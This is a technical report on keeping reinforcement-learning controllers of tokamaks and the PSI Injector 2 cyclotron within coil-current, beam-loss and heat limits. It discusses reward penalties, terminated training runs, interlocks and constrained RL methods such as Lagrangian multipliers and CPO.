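# How neural controllers of tokamaks and particle accelerators are kept within hardware limits

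## What can be damaged, and what stands between the network and the machine

A neural controller is a neural network that reads a machine's sensors and computes commands for its actuators, the parts that act on the machine. Researchers have used neural controllers on tokamaks, which hold hot plasma in a magnetic field for nuclear fusion research, and on particle accelerators, which drive beams of charged particles to high energy. Both machines operate close to their hardware limits, so a wrong command can overload a magnet coil, send beam into a metal wall or end a plasma so abruptly that it strains the vessel.

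An operating limit is a value of current, voltage, beam loss, temperature or plasma state that the machine must not exceed. Engineers use several layers of protection to keep the network from pushing the machine past these limits. Some layers act only during training, others run alongside the network on the machine, and the outermost do not depend on it.

### Tokamaks

A tokamak is a ring-shaped vacuum vessel with magnet coils around it. The gas inside is so hot that it has become plasma, a mixture of free electrons and ions that conducts electricity and responds to magnetic fields. Toroidal field coils produce a field that runs the long way round the ring. A current of a hundred thousand amperes or more, the plasma current, flows through the plasma and adds a field that runs the short way round. The two fields combine into helical field lines, which confine the plasma. Subbotin, Sorokin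 and colleagues (2025) write in *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* that a separate set of coils, the poloidal field coils, is used to drive the plasma current, set the plasma's shape and position, keep it stable and control its exhaust.

Neural controllers command these steering coils. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave, Felici et al., 2022), one network commanded all 19 control coils of TCV, a research tokamak in Lausanne. The network outputs a voltage request for each coil's power supply, and the current that builds up in response produces the magnetic field. On DIII-D, a mid-size tokamak in San Diego, the request goes to choppers, circuits that switch a supply on and off quickly to set its average voltage.

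Operators often stretch the plasma vertically because a tall cross-section holds heat better. The field that stretches it also pulls at its top and bottom. Once the plasma drifts up or down, the pull in that direction grows and the drift accelerates until the plasma hits the wall. This is the vertical instability. On TCV, Degrave and colleagues estimated its growth rate at 150 Hz for an elongation (height over width) of 1.44 and at more than 1.4 kHz for an elongation of 1.9. If these are exponential rates, an uncorrected drift grows by a factor of 2.7 in about 7 milliseconds at the lower elongation and about 0.7 milliseconds at the higher one.

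Another quantity to watch is the edge safety factor, the number of times a field line at the plasma's edge travels the long way round the ring for each turn the short way. More plasma current lowers it, and below about two the plasma becomes violently unstable. This can cause a disruption, a sudden loss of the plasma that puts large heat and force on the machine. A disruption also cuts short the shot, or discharge, which is one run of the tokamak from plasma formation to shutdown. A small research device may survive many disruptions, but a larger one may not withstand certain kinds at all.

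### Proton accelerators

The main accelerator in this report is Injector 2, a cyclotron at the Paul Scherrer Institute (PSI) in Switzerland. *First Experimental Demonstration of Reinforcement Learning-Based Tuning on the PSI Injector 2* (Haj Tahar, Joho and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments in which a neural network tuned its beam. In a cyclotron, magnets bend protons into a widening spiral, and oscillating electric fields in cavities called resonators accelerate them on every turn. Injector 2 has four large sector magnets, a main coil circuit that sets the overall field, trim coils that correct it locally, and four resonators. Protons enter at 0.87 MeV (million electronvolts) and leave at 72 MeV, after 60 to 89 turns in the configurations used in these experiments.

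Protons that stray from the spiral hit metal parts of the machine. Loss monitors, here ionisation chambers near the point of extraction, measure this beam loss. The stray protons heat the parts they hit and make them radioactive. This activation lasts after the beam is off and makes the machine harder to service. At 2 mA, the current at which operators set up each configuration, the 72 MeV beam carries 144 kW. Haj Tahar and colleagues trained their network at 20 µA, where the beam carries 1.4 kW, to keep the risk of activation low if the beam became unstable.

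### How a learned policy works

The networks in both cases come from reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and error. Anzalone (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics*, gives the standard terms. At each time step an agent receives an observation, for example a set of sensor readings, and returns an action, for example a set of coil voltages. It then receives a reward, a single number that scores the outcome. The rule that maps observations to actions is the policy. A learned policy, in what follows, is a neural network that turns sensor readings into actuator commands and owes its behaviour to this kind of training. An episode is one run of such steps from start to finish. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that fix its behaviour, so as to raise the expected value of the return

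G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks later ones. Rewards beyond roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps count for little. Both the TCV and the PSI group set γ to 0.99, which gives a horizon of about 100 steps. At TCV, where a step lasts 0.1 milliseconds, that is 10 milliseconds. A coil that takes a second to overheat lies far beyond that horizon, so its overheating has almost no weight in training unless the designer attaches a penalty to something that happens earlier, such as the rise in current.

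On TCV, the network received measurements from 34 flux loops and 38 magnetic probes, the coil currents, and the targets for the shot. The reward scored how closely the plasma matched those targets. Degrave and colleagues ran 5,000 copies of a plasma simulator in parallel, usually for one to three days, and most episodes covered one second of plasma. During training, the network added random variation to its commands to find better ones. For the experiment, the team removed the variation, froze the weights and loaded the network into the control computer.

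The PSI group pretrained some policies on a model fitted to more than 63 days of operating data, but did the final training on the live machine with real beam. The policy's 14 inputs included eight beam phases and readings from two loss monitors, and its 14 outputs were twelve trim-coil currents, the main coil current and one resonator voltage. Training on the live machine makes protection much more important, because a bad exploratory command moves a real beam, whereas in a simulator it only wastes a little computing time. A policy trained in a simulator and then frozen has a different problem. No simulator matches its machine exactly, and the machine drifts with temperature and wear, so the policy may encounter states that were absent from its training.

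### Three families of limits

**Coil current and voltage.** A coil's heating rises with the square of its current, and the mechanical forces on it rise with the current too. Exceeding the current limit can overheat or deform the coil, or make its supply switch off in the middle of a shot. Reaching a voltage limit does harm less directly, by letting the plasma move where the controller does not want it. *Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets* (Sorokin, Stokolesov et al., 2026) reports this effect in simulations of DIII-D. Its policy placed the X-point, where field lines cross at the plasma's boundary, within 1.7 cm of the target for an ordinary shape, but missed by 8.2 cm for the shape that demanded the largest current changes from a fixed supply voltage. Some limits concern the current's direction. On TCV, a coil's supply can stick at zero output if the current changes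 direction while the controller requests too little voltage.

**Beam loss.** Schmidt (2016), in *Machine Protection and Interlock Systems for Circular Machines*, gives rough damage levels for fast impacts by high-energy proton beams about a millimetre wide. At full energy, 10 to 100 joules is enough to quench a superconducting magnet of the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, which means the magnet loses its superconductivity and operation stops. Superconducting cavities suffer damage from about a kilojoule. Vacuum chambers and ordinary magnets withstand impacts up to somewhere between one and ten megajoules, and above that all of these components suffer massive damage. Schmidt warns that these figures need much more research. They also do not apply to a 72 MeV cyclotron, whose protons stop within a centimetre of copper. The everyday concerns there are activation and local heating at high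 current.

**Heat on the walls.** The boundary of a tokamak plasma determines where its heat lands. Much of the heat flows to the armoured plates of the divertor, and operators sometimes sweep the plasma back and forth to spread the load. Too much heat in one place erodes or melts the surface, and the debris can contaminate the plasma and set off a disruption. A controller can approach this limit even when no single command is bad. In one DIII-D shot with stronger heating than its reference case, the policy of Subbotin and colleagues kept the plasma's centre on target, but the outer boundary moved markedly closer to the wall. They attributed the shift to higher plasma pressure combined with total coil currents 15% lower than in the reference.

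### Soft and hard limits

A soft limit is one that the designer discourages the policy from crossing, usually by subtracting reward when the policy approaches or crosses it. A hard limit is one that some mechanism enforces whatever the network computes. *High-Fidelity Data-Driven Dynamics Model for Reinforcement Learning-based Control in HL-3 Tokamak* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes the use of both on HL-3, a tokamak in Chengdu. The software imposed a hard limit on coil voltages by capping their changes at 20 volts per millisecond. The power modules also allow each coil current to cross zero only once, and the group treated this as a soft limit, relying on a penalty during training.

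So the words "soft" and "hard" describe how a limit is treated, not how much it matters to the hardware. The zero-crossing rule comes from the hardware just as the voltage rule does. They are probably treated differently because voltage is the command itself, which a line of code can check and trim, while current depends on earlier commands and the plasma's response. To enforce a current limit, a component needs a model that predicts how a command will affect the current.

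A penalty is also only one term in the reward, so a policy that maximises the sum may breach a limit slightly if doing so greatly improves tracking. The weight of the penalty determines how often this happens. Anzalone argues that limits such as quench thresholds cannot be soft, since one violation may do irreversible damage, yet finds that accelerator projects have so far relied on penalties, resetting the episode after a violation, and cautious trimming of commands, none of which carries a formal guarantee. The risk is lower than this suggests because these projects ran on machines with their own protection. At PSI, the group added its software checks to the site's standard protection systems.

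### The layers, from the network outward

1. Penalties and termination conditions act during training: the designer subtracts reward near a limit and ends the simulated run, usually with a large negative reward, when the policy crosses it.
2. Explicit constraints also act during training, in what theorists call a constrained Markov decision process, where the algorithm maximises reward while it keeps separate costs, such as beam loss, under stated budgets.
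3. Clipping replaces a command outside a fixed range, or one that changes too fast, by the nearest permitted one.
4. A safety filter, or shield, checks each command against a model of the machine and changes it if it would lead out of the operating envelope, the set of states in which the machine respects every operating limit.
5. A fallback controller, usually a conventional one, takes over when software or an operator withdraws the learned policy, and the moment when control passes is the handover.
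6. A supervisor, part of the plasma control system (the real-time computers and software that run a tokamak discharge), watches the shot and chooses which controllers and goals are active.
7. An interlock stops the beam, the power or the controller when a monitored signal leaves its permitted range, and the most trustworthy interlocks are hardware that works independently of the policy and its computer.

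Few experiments have used every layer of protection. For TCV, Degrave and colleagues relied on ending simulated training episodes when the controller crossed certain limits, including those on coil current and the edge safety factor. They said this training does not guarantee freedom from disruptions, and advised keeping a simpler fallback controller or an interlock on tokamaks that tolerate disruptions less well.

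The order of the protection layers matters less than their independence. A layer that reads the same faulty sensor as the controller fails along with it. This can also happen without a neural network. In March 2011, one beam position monitor at the LHC gave a false large reading. The conventional feedback system tried to correct an error that did not exist and pushed the beam further and further aside until it was lost. Schmidt suggests checking a different signal, the strength of the corrector magnets.

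### Control cycles and the time to act

Every controller works in cycles: read the sensors, compute, send commands. The lengths of these cycles differ by a factor of a hundred thousand.

| Machine | Control rate | Time per cycle | What the policy commands | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCV | 10 kHz | 0.1 ms | 19 coil voltages | Degrave and colleagues |
| DIII-D, shape control | 4 kHz | 0.25 ms | Choppers for 18 coils | Subbotin and colleagues |
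| HL-3 | 1 kHz | 1 ms | 17 coil voltages | Wu and colleagues |
| PSI Injector 2 | One step per 10 s | 10 s | 12 trim coils, main coil, one resonator voltage | Haj Tahar and colleagues |

In the fastest cases, the plasma determines how quickly the controller must act. The severe vertical instability on TCV grows on a timescale of 0.7 milliseconds, which allows seven control cycles at 10 kHz, fewer than three at 4 kHz and less than one at 1 kHz. Growth rates differ between machines, and HL-3 ran a much less elongated plasma, so these counts compare only control rates. DIII-D has a separate vertical loop at 20 kHz, which can run alongside the learned policy. At PSI, the magnet determines the timescale. After a small change in the main coil current, the beam took nearly 60 seconds to settle, and the group cut this to about 10 seconds by briefly overshooting the new current, within the interlock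 limits.

Any layer that inspects commands must finish within the control cycle. TCV's control computer leaves 50 microseconds of each 100-microsecond cycle for the control algorithm, and the network must already run in that time. Clipping takes almost no time, but a safety filter that solves an optimisation problem at each step is much harder to fit in. It would be harder still at the KARA storage ring in Karlsruhe, where Anzalone reports that a learned policy on a special-purpose chip completes its loop in 2.8 microseconds. At PSI, the cycle is long enough for a filter to run a sizeable simulation before every command.

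A short cycle has an advantage of its own, because a wrong command does not last long. For a simple magnet circuit, Schmidt gives the current after a supply jumps from its nominal voltage V to a faulty voltage V′ as

I(t) = I₀ · [e^(−t/τ) + (V′/V)(1 − e^(−t/τ))]

where I₀ is the nominal current and τ, the coil's inductance divided by its resistance, measures how sluggishly the current follows. Take, for illustration, a coil with τ of one second and a fault that applies ten times the nominal voltage in the wrong direction. After one TCV cycle the current has changed by about 0.1%. If the fault persists for a tenth of a second, a thousand cycles, the current has fallen to zero and begun to reverse. A fallback controller that notices within a few milliseconds therefore has a mild problem to solve, provided that the plasma is still where it should be.

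A limit on how fast commands can change must be defined per unit of time, not per control step. Sorokin and colleagues trained their policy at 1 kHz and ran it at 4 kHz with no loss of performance. A cap of 20 volts per step would permit 20 volts per millisecond at 1 kHz but 80 at 4 kHz, unless someone rescaled it.

With a ten-second cycle, a wrong command stays in force until the next one, and beam losses can develop much faster than that. According to Schmidt, the time from failure to loss ranges from nanoseconds to many seconds. The worst magnet supply failure at the LHC shifts the beam by one standard deviation of its width in about 0.7 milliseconds, so the designers required the protection there to detect the fault and remove the beam in under a millisecond. No active system can respond in time to the fastest failures, which occur in the pulsed magnets that inject and extract the beam,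 and only blocks of absorbing material help. Between steps, a slow policy cannot respond and an operator may be too late, so the machine depends on interlocks that monitor the beam continuously.

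## Limits taught during training through penalties and terminated runs

Penalties and termination conditions, the innermost layer of protection, do not run on the tokamak itself. Only their effect on the network's weights remains.

### Rewards and terminations on TCV

For the TCV controller, Degrave and colleagues set objectives such as the plasma current and the position of the plasma's boundary. At each step, they scored each objective from 0 to 1 based on the difference between its actual and target values. They combined the scores into one reward, also from 0 to 1, with a formula that gives the worst score the most influence. They then rescaled the reward so that each of the 10,000 control steps in a second earns at most 0.01, and a perfect second earns 100.

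*Control of tokamak plasmas through Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Felici, 2022) lists the reward components available for TCV. Those that concern hardware include the currents in two families of shaping coils, the difference in current between the two ohmic coils (which drive the plasma current), and a penalty for requesting voltages outside the permitted range.

Termination conditions are blunter than penalties because they end the run. Felici gives the examples of a coil current over its limit, a plasma too far from its target, and a failure of the simulator's solver to converge. The simulator advances in steps of 20 microseconds, five for every command, and checks the conditions at each step, so a limit crossed briefly between two commands still ends the run.

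The solver condition keeps the policy out of states that the simulator cannot compute, where anything the policy learned would be useless, but it does not protect the machine itself.

Published thresholds are easier to find for a more recent policy. In *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development*, Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues (2026) trained a policy for EAST, a superconducting tokamak in Hefei, entirely in simulation. The policy starts with a small round plasma touching the inner wall, raises its current, moves it off the wall and stretches it into a tall shape with two X-points. A run ends early under the following conditions.

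| What the condition watches | The run ends when |
|---|---|
| Survival of the plasma | no equilibrium exists, the plasma current falls below 20 kA, the plasma's half-width falls below 0.2 m, or the edge safety factor falls below 2.0 |
| Distance from the target | a boundary point is more than 0.2 m off, or the plasma current more than 50 kA off |
| The plasma after it has left the wall | it touches the wall again, an X-point is more than 0.2 m off, or the magnetic flux at the two X-points differs by more than 0.1 |
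| The central solenoid | the gap between its highest and lowest coil currents grows by more than 9.5 kA |

Only the last row concerns the coils directly. The rated coil current of 12.5 kA is not in the table because the group built that limit into the range of possible commands. A run that reaches its full length of 1.2 seconds receives no penalty.

In three test runs that the group describes in detail, the policy stayed well clear of these conditions. The gap in the solenoid grew by at most 4.6 kA and the edge safety factor never fell below 5. But the safety factor at the plasma's centre settled at 0.5 to 0.6. In a real tokamak, a central value below one usually causes sawteeth, repeated collapses of the central temperature. No condition in the table covers the centre, so the policy incurred no penalty for the low value.

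In the same experiment, a reward term and a termination condition had different effects. A policy can earn a comfortable reward by keeping the plasma on the wall, so it may never attempt the difficult step of detaching it. To prevent this, Adishchev and colleagues added a bonus of 1 per step once the plasma has detached, equal to the maximum reward from all the other objectives combined. The policy then stretched the plasma much faster than its targets specified. The group attributes this to the bonus loosening every other objective around the transition, except those backed by a termination condition.

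*Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (2026) describes a policy that controls only the plasma's height, by adjusting a single voltage. A training run ends early if the plasma strays 5 cm from the midplane.

### Power supplies that stick

On the real TCV, a coil's power supply can stick when the current reverses at too low a voltage. The simulated supplies have a constant bias, a delay, and an offset that varies from run to run, but they never stick. A policy trained on them could let a current drift slowly through zero and lose the use of that coil on the real machine.

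Degrave and colleagues added a reward term that penalizes coil currents near zero, rather than modeling how the power supply can stick when the current reverses. A reversing current must still pass through zero, so crossing quickly minimizes the penalty. The trained policy learned to raise the voltage at each reversal, which also keeps the real supply from sticking.

They call the technique learned-region avoidance, and they also used it for plasma regimes that the simulator represents poorly. With it, designers can train on an imperfect simulator without first fixing it, provided someone already knows where it is inaccurate. At HL-3, Wu and colleagues similarly applied a penalty of 1 per coil for repeated zero crossings.

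### How far ahead a penalty reaches

A penalty changes the policy only if it is large enough and near enough in time. The figures below are arithmetic from the published TCV settings and do not appear in the work of Degrave and colleagues. With a discount factor of 0.99 and steps of 0.1 milliseconds, a reward or penalty n steps ahead has a weight of 0.99ⁿ. The best possible future earns 0.01 at every step, and its discounted value is

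0.01 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …) = 0.01 / (1 − 0.99) = 1

So perfect tracking from now on is worth at most 1, and a penalty's size matters only relative to that number. The last column of the table gives the penalty that would cancel all of this future reward.

| Time until the limit | Steps | Weight today | Penalty worth as much as all future reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 10 | 0.90 | 1.1 |
| 10 ms | 100 | 0.37 | 2.7 |
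| 20 ms | 200 | 0.13 | 7.5 |
| 50 ms | 500 | 0.0066 | about 150 |
| 100 ms | 1,000 | 0.00004 | about 23,000 |

A penalty 50 milliseconds in the future carries less than 1% of the weight of an immediate one. Increasing the penalty does little to help, because each tenfold increase extends its influence by only about 23 milliseconds.

The same penalty can also be large in one project and small in another. In the EAST simulation, the reward is at most 2 per step and the discount factor is again 0.99, so the discounted sum of future rewards can reach 200. A penalty of 10 would be a twentieth of that maximum, but ten times the maximum for a TCV policy.

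### Limits that arrive slowly

A TCV policy can still learn to avoid some limits that are more than 50 milliseconds away. A coil current that climbs towards its limit for 300 milliseconds eventually comes within 10 milliseconds of it, where the penalty has most of its weight. If the power supply can still reverse the climb in that time, training will produce a policy that does so. The remaining danger is from limits that the controller cannot back away from at short notice.

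A controller has to steer away from some limits well in advance, such as the current limit of the ohmic coils. These coils drive the plasma current as the primary winding of a transformer, which works only while their own current keeps changing. Over a long shot, that current moves steadily towards its limit, and a last-moment correction would mean giving up the plasma current. Suppose one trajectory tracks the targets perfectly but ends at such a limit, while a safe one earns 10% less reward at every step. If the penalty for reaching the limit is 10, the first trajectory has the higher return whenever the limit is more than about 47 milliseconds away, so training would favour it.

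In the EAST simulation, Adishchev and colleagues base the reward partly on how much margin each coil has left before its rated current. They also score the current in a coil inside the vessel, as a proxy for vertical stability. Both measures worsen gradually, so the policy loses reward long before a run would end.

Longer control steps also extend the horizon. The EAST policy acts every millisecond, so the same discount factor gives a horizon of 100 milliseconds instead of 10. Adishchev and colleagues consider this long enough to account for the currents that field changes induce in the vessel and for the limits on how fast coil currents can change. It is too short for fuelling, because the density takes tens to hundreds of milliseconds to respond to the gas valve. A TCV policy could not adopt the longer step, because TCV's most elongated plasmas need faster correction. Its designers could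 instead raise the discount factor to 0.9999, which would give a horizon of one second. The training algorithm would then have to estimate much longer sums of reward from noisy trials, which is usually slower and less reliable.

Slow limits also take a lot of computing time to simulate. *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (Tracey, Michi and colleagues, 2023) reports that each simulated control step takes about two seconds to compute during training, or roughly five hours for one second of plasma. At that rate a ten-second shot would take more than two days, and training needs a great many shots.

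Tracey and colleagues shortened training by splitting a discharge into chunks and training on them in parallel. In one task this cut training time from 40 hours to about 10. They were concerned that a policy might learn to drive the coils hard, because each chunk begins with freshly calculated coil currents and the next reset would erase the consequences. They did not observe this, and credit the simulators that kept running the full discharge, generally a quarter to a half of them. A policy trained on three chunks then ran on TCV without noticeable artefacts.

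Some policies keep working for longer than they were trained to run. On DIII-D, Subbotin and colleagues tested this by extending the control period from 0.5 to 3 seconds, and the policy held the plasma to the end. This is encouraging, but it does not test how the policy behaves near any limit that the coils did not approach.

### Choosing where the cost begins

A cost on an approaching limit needs a starting point and a slope. Tracey and colleagues set both with two numbers, called good and bad. An error at or below good scores 1, and an error equal to bad scores 0.1. In between, and beyond, the score for an error x is

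score = 2 / (1 + 19ᵘ), where u = (x − good) / (bad − good)

The 2022 controller scored errors in the plasma's shape using a good value of 5 millimetres and a bad value of 5 centimetres. An error of 2 millimetres therefore scored 1, the same as no error, and an error of 1 centimetre scored 0.84. Tracey and colleagues tried good and bad values of 0 and 2.5 centimetres, which gave the same errors scores of 0.88 and 0.47. In a simple task where the policy only had to hold the plasma still, this change cut the simulated shape error from 0.57 to 0.20 centimetres.

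The same scaling works for a coil current. If a designer set the good value at 80% of the limit and the bad value at the limit, the policy would lose no score below 80% but most of it by 100%. The gap between the two values would act as a safety margin. But the score falls smoothly past the limit, so the penalty discourages crossing the limit without preventing it.

How easily good tracking can outweigh a low score for the coil depends on the way the designer combines the scores. Tracey and colleagues used a weighted formula named SmoothMax:

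reward = Σ wᵢxᵢe^(αxᵢ) / Σ wᵢe^(αxᵢ)

where xᵢ are the scores, wᵢ their weights, and α a number that the designer picks, normally negative. Take a policy with a score of 0.95 for tracking and 0.1 for a coil current near its limit, weighted equally. With α at zero the reward is the plain average, 0.53. With α at −1, the value that Wu and colleagues chose for HL-3, it is 0.35. With α at −5, as in the EAST simulation, it is 0.11, and good tracking can hardly make up for the overloaded coil. Adishchev and colleagues chose −5 for this reason.

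Scoring a policy strictly from the start can make training harder. Tracey and colleagues did this with a narrow score for the X-points in a harder task, where the policy had to bring two X-points together. The policy usually failed to form the shape at all, and the average boundary error rose from 1.1 to 4.5 centimetres. Almost every early attempt scored near zero on the X-points, and with a strongly negative α that hid any progress elsewhere. Training first with the loose score and then with the narrow one worked much better, cutting the X-point error from 0.67 to 0.29 centimetres. The same difficulty probably arises when a designer imposes tight limits on a policy before it can hold a plasma.

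### A penalty for abrupt voltage changes on EAST

Superconducting coils pose a particular problem because their power supplies can apply only limited voltage and the coils sit far from the plasma. Wang and Wang, in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Plasma Shape Control via Isoflux Scheme on Superconductor Tokamak*, designed a reward for EAST with these limits in mind. The coils there cannot affect the plasma in less than about 20 milliseconds. The policy replaced a conventional controller in the isoflux scheme, which keeps the magnetic flux equal at chosen boundary points and at the X-point. It sent voltage commands to the coils 1,000 times a second.

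The tracking part of the reward resembles the good and bad scaling, with a third threshold, called stop, beyond which the score is zero. Wang and Wang then subtract a penalty proportional to

√( Σ (aᵢ,ₜ − aᵢ,ₜ₋₁)² )

where aᵢ,ₜ is the command to coil i at step t and the sum runs over the 12 commands. The penalty is zero if the commands stay as they were and grows with the size of the jump. It favours smooth commands that the supplies can follow.

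*State-Space Model-Enabled Reinforcement Learning for Magnetic Configuration Control on EXL-50U* (2026) reports experiments with no additional penalty on the policy's commands. The reward depended mainly on how well the policy tracked the plasma's current and position.

Smooth commands can still be unsafe. A constant voltage incurs no penalty, but it makes the current in a superconducting coil keep rising, because the coil has almost no resistance. The reward and the network's inputs both omit the coil currents and their limits. The inputs are eight flux differences, two field components at the X-point and the error in plasma current, each with its previous 20 values.

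In one EAST shot, the policy took control three seconds into the discharge. The machine's protection ended the shot 2.06 seconds later because the current in one coil had passed 12.5 kA. The training runs had simulated two seconds of plasma. Wang and Wang describe the overcurrent as unforeseen during training and attribute it to input data unlike the training data. That may have contributed, but the policy received no coil currents and its reward ignored them, so it could hardly have learned to respect a current limit.

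Wang and Wang rescaled and filtered the signals from the X-point, and later shots lasted longer. One ended when another coil exceeded its limit, while the plasma current was already falling, and one ran to completion. The field error at the X-point was 7.1 millitesla in the completed shot and 2.1 millitesla in the interrupted one. Wang and Wang call the fix provisional.

### What the training guarantees

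This method can show only that a policy avoids the limits in the simulated cases that have been run. If a group tests a finished policy in 1,000 random simulations and none crosses a limit, the chance of a crossing in the next simulation is below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. That figure applies only to simulated plasmas drawn from the same ranges as the tests, and it guarantees nothing about the real device.

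Even in simulation, the policy's success depends on the targets the operator sets. Adishchev and colleagues tested their policy on 1,024 combinations of targets. It detached the plasma from the wall in 86% of them, but the plasma was still detached at the end in only 58%, and in 28% for the highest range of plasma currents. Not every failure crossed a hardware limit, since a plasma can survive while touching the wall. The group believes many of these targets are not achievable without extra heating.

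The gap between simulator and machine is hard to measure. On TCV, Tracey and colleagues compared two policies for holding a plasma still. The policy trained with a narrow reward had about half the shape error of the other in simulation (0.18 cm against 0.35 cm) but a larger error on the machine (0.86 cm against 0.70 cm). The resistivity of the real plasma was near the edge of the range used in training, and they suspect that its effects on the coil currents and the rest of the machine built up over the shot. If so, a policy that had never crossed a slow limit in training could cross one on the machine in the same way. In the task with two X-points, a policy trained with a sharper reward halved the position error of an earlier controller, then lost the plasma to a vertical instability 0.58 seconds after taking over. One shot is not enough to tell whether the sharper reward caused the loss.

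Still, unlike later layers, this method adds no computation to the control cycle and can use quantities that no sensor reports in real time. The simulator computes the edge safety factor and the exact position of every X-point, so a designer can base penalties on them directly, whereas a component that checks commands on the machine has to estimate them first.

Training with penalties and terminated runs affects the whole trajectory, not just the last command before a limit. When Degrave and colleagues specified only the plasma's position and current, and not its shape, the policy produced a plasma of low elongation, which has no vertical instability. A filter that acts only at the edge of the operating envelope might have kept a more elongated plasma under control, but it would not have chosen one that was easier to control.

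The weight of each penalty is hard to choose. Felici describes some trial and error before the team found one reward function that worked for most cases, and in a 2023 talk Degrave and colleagues said it had taken several iterations of reward design to achieve stability. The weight has no physical unit, and although an engineer may know that a coil can tolerate a small overcurrent in one shot out of a hundred, no formula converts that tolerance into a weight. The designer has to guess a weight, train for a day or more, count the violations and try again, unless the training algorithm accepts the tolerance directly as a constraint.

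## Reinforcement learning with explicit constraint budgets

A constrained Markov decision process accepts such a tolerance as a number. It is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with one or more costs kept apart from the reward. At every step the policy earns a reward and may also incur a cost, for example 1 if a coil's current is above 90% of its rating and 0 otherwise. Each cost has a budget. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, state the problem as

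maximise J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

subject to Jₖ(π) = E[cₖ,₀ + γcₖ,₁ + γ²cₖ,₂ + …] ≤ dₖ for every cost k

where π is the policy, E the average over many episodes, and dₖ the budget for cost k. A policy gains nothing by pushing a cost further below its budget, whereas a penalty keeps taking reward for every violation.

The discount factor γ shrinks later costs as well as later rewards, so a late violation uses less of the budget than an early one, and the budget is hard to read as a physical quantity. *TRC* (2023), a paper on tail risk, writes the budget as d/(1 − γ), so the designer can set d as an allowed cost per step. For shots of fixed length, it is simpler to leave the costs undiscounted, which the formulation in *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) permits. The examples below count undiscounted violations per shot.

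### The multiplier as an adjustable penalty

The usual solution is the Lagrangian method, which puts the cost back into a single objective with a weight λ, the multiplier. For one cost c with budget d,

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d)

Training looks for the policy that maximizes L when λ ≥ 0 is chosen to minimize it. If a policy's expected cost exceeds the budget, the bracket is positive and increasing λ lowers L without limit, so that policy cannot be the solution. If the expected cost is under budget, L is smallest at λ = 0, where it equals the return.

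The slope of L with respect to λ is −(J_c − d). A downhill step of size η therefore adds η(J_c − d) to λ, and a floor at zero keeps λ from becoming a bonus for violations:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_c − d))

While λ is fixed, the term λd is the same for every policy, so improving the policy means maximising the expected sum of r − λc. As *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) points out, methods for ordinary reinforcement learning can do this without change. The result is a penalty like those used for TCV, except that training finds its weight. One round goes as follows:

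1. Run a batch of simulated shots with the current policy and record the reward and cost at each step.
2. Add up the cost of each shot and average over the batch to estimate J_c.
3. Adjust λ with the rule above.
4. Subtract λ times the cost from the reward at each step.
5. Update the network's weights on the adjusted rewards, often with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that limits how far the policy can move on one batch.
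6. Start again with the new policy.

Here is an invented run with a budget of one violation per shot and η = 0.1.

| Round | Average violations per shot | λ after the update |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.74 |

The multiplier is at its highest when violations have fallen to the budget, so it pushes them lower than necessary, then shrinks until they return, and the cycle repeats. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) traced this to the update rule, which sums past errors. Control engineers call this integral control, and it oscillates when badly tuned. They added a term proportional to the present excess and another for its rate of change. Adding a proportional term of 0.1 × (J_c − d) would change the weights in the table to 0.80, 1.00, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.68,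 so the penalty would peak in round 2, while violations were still well over budget. In simulated robot tasks, the new terms damped the oscillations and sharply reduced violations.

In theory, the Lagrangian method reaches the best policy within the budget, given unlimited data. The proofs assume that λ changes more slowly than the policy, so, as Stooke and colleagues note, training may first produce many policies that exceed the budget. This does no harm in a simulator, but the final training at PSI used real beam, so each of these policies would have lost protons.

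### Constrained policy optimisation

Achiam and colleagues designed constrained policy optimisation (CPO) so that intermediate policies would also stay within the budget or close to it. At each update, the algorithm considers only policies close to the current one and, among those whose estimated cost fits the budget, picks the one with the highest estimated return. The estimates come from data gathered with the current policy, so they are reliable only for policies close to it. CPO measures closeness by the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities that two policies give to each action, and requires it to stay below a radius δ.

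Achiam and colleagues proved a bound on how far one such update can overshoot:

J_c(new policy) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γε / (1 − γ)²

Here ε is the largest change in expected cost, over all states, when the new policy chooses one action and the old policy chooses all later ones. With γ = 0.99 and, for illustration, δ = 0.01, the overshoot can reach 1,400 times ε. If a step costs at most 1, the discounted cost of any policy is at most 100, so the bound gives no information once ε exceeds about 0.07, which makes the guarantee weak for a fast plasma controller.

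The practical evidence for CPO is also mixed. Stooke and colleagues cite a comparison on Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks, in which plain Lagrangian algorithms did as well as CPO or better. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes CPO as nearly satisfying constraints, and PPO with a multiplier as simple to add to existing code.

### Carrying the remaining budget as an input

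A policy that observes only the machine's current state has no information about how much of its budget it has used. Sootla and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that must cross a hazardous area and uses up budget for every moment it is inside. Two routes cross, and each stays within the budget. A robot that arrives at the crossing by one route and leaves by the other can exceed the budget, although each choice looks safe based on its current position alone.

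Their remedy, state augmentation, gives the policy one more input, the remaining budget z. It starts at d and follows

zₜ₊₁ = (zₜ − cₜ) / γ_c

where γ_c is the discount factor for costs. With γ_c = 1 this is plain subtraction. A policy tuning a cyclotron could then explore freely at the start of a shift and become cautious as its allowance of lost beam ran down. *PowerZooJax* (2026), a benchmark of simulated power grids, includes a version that trains ordinary PPO on the enlarged input, next to versions with a multiplier.

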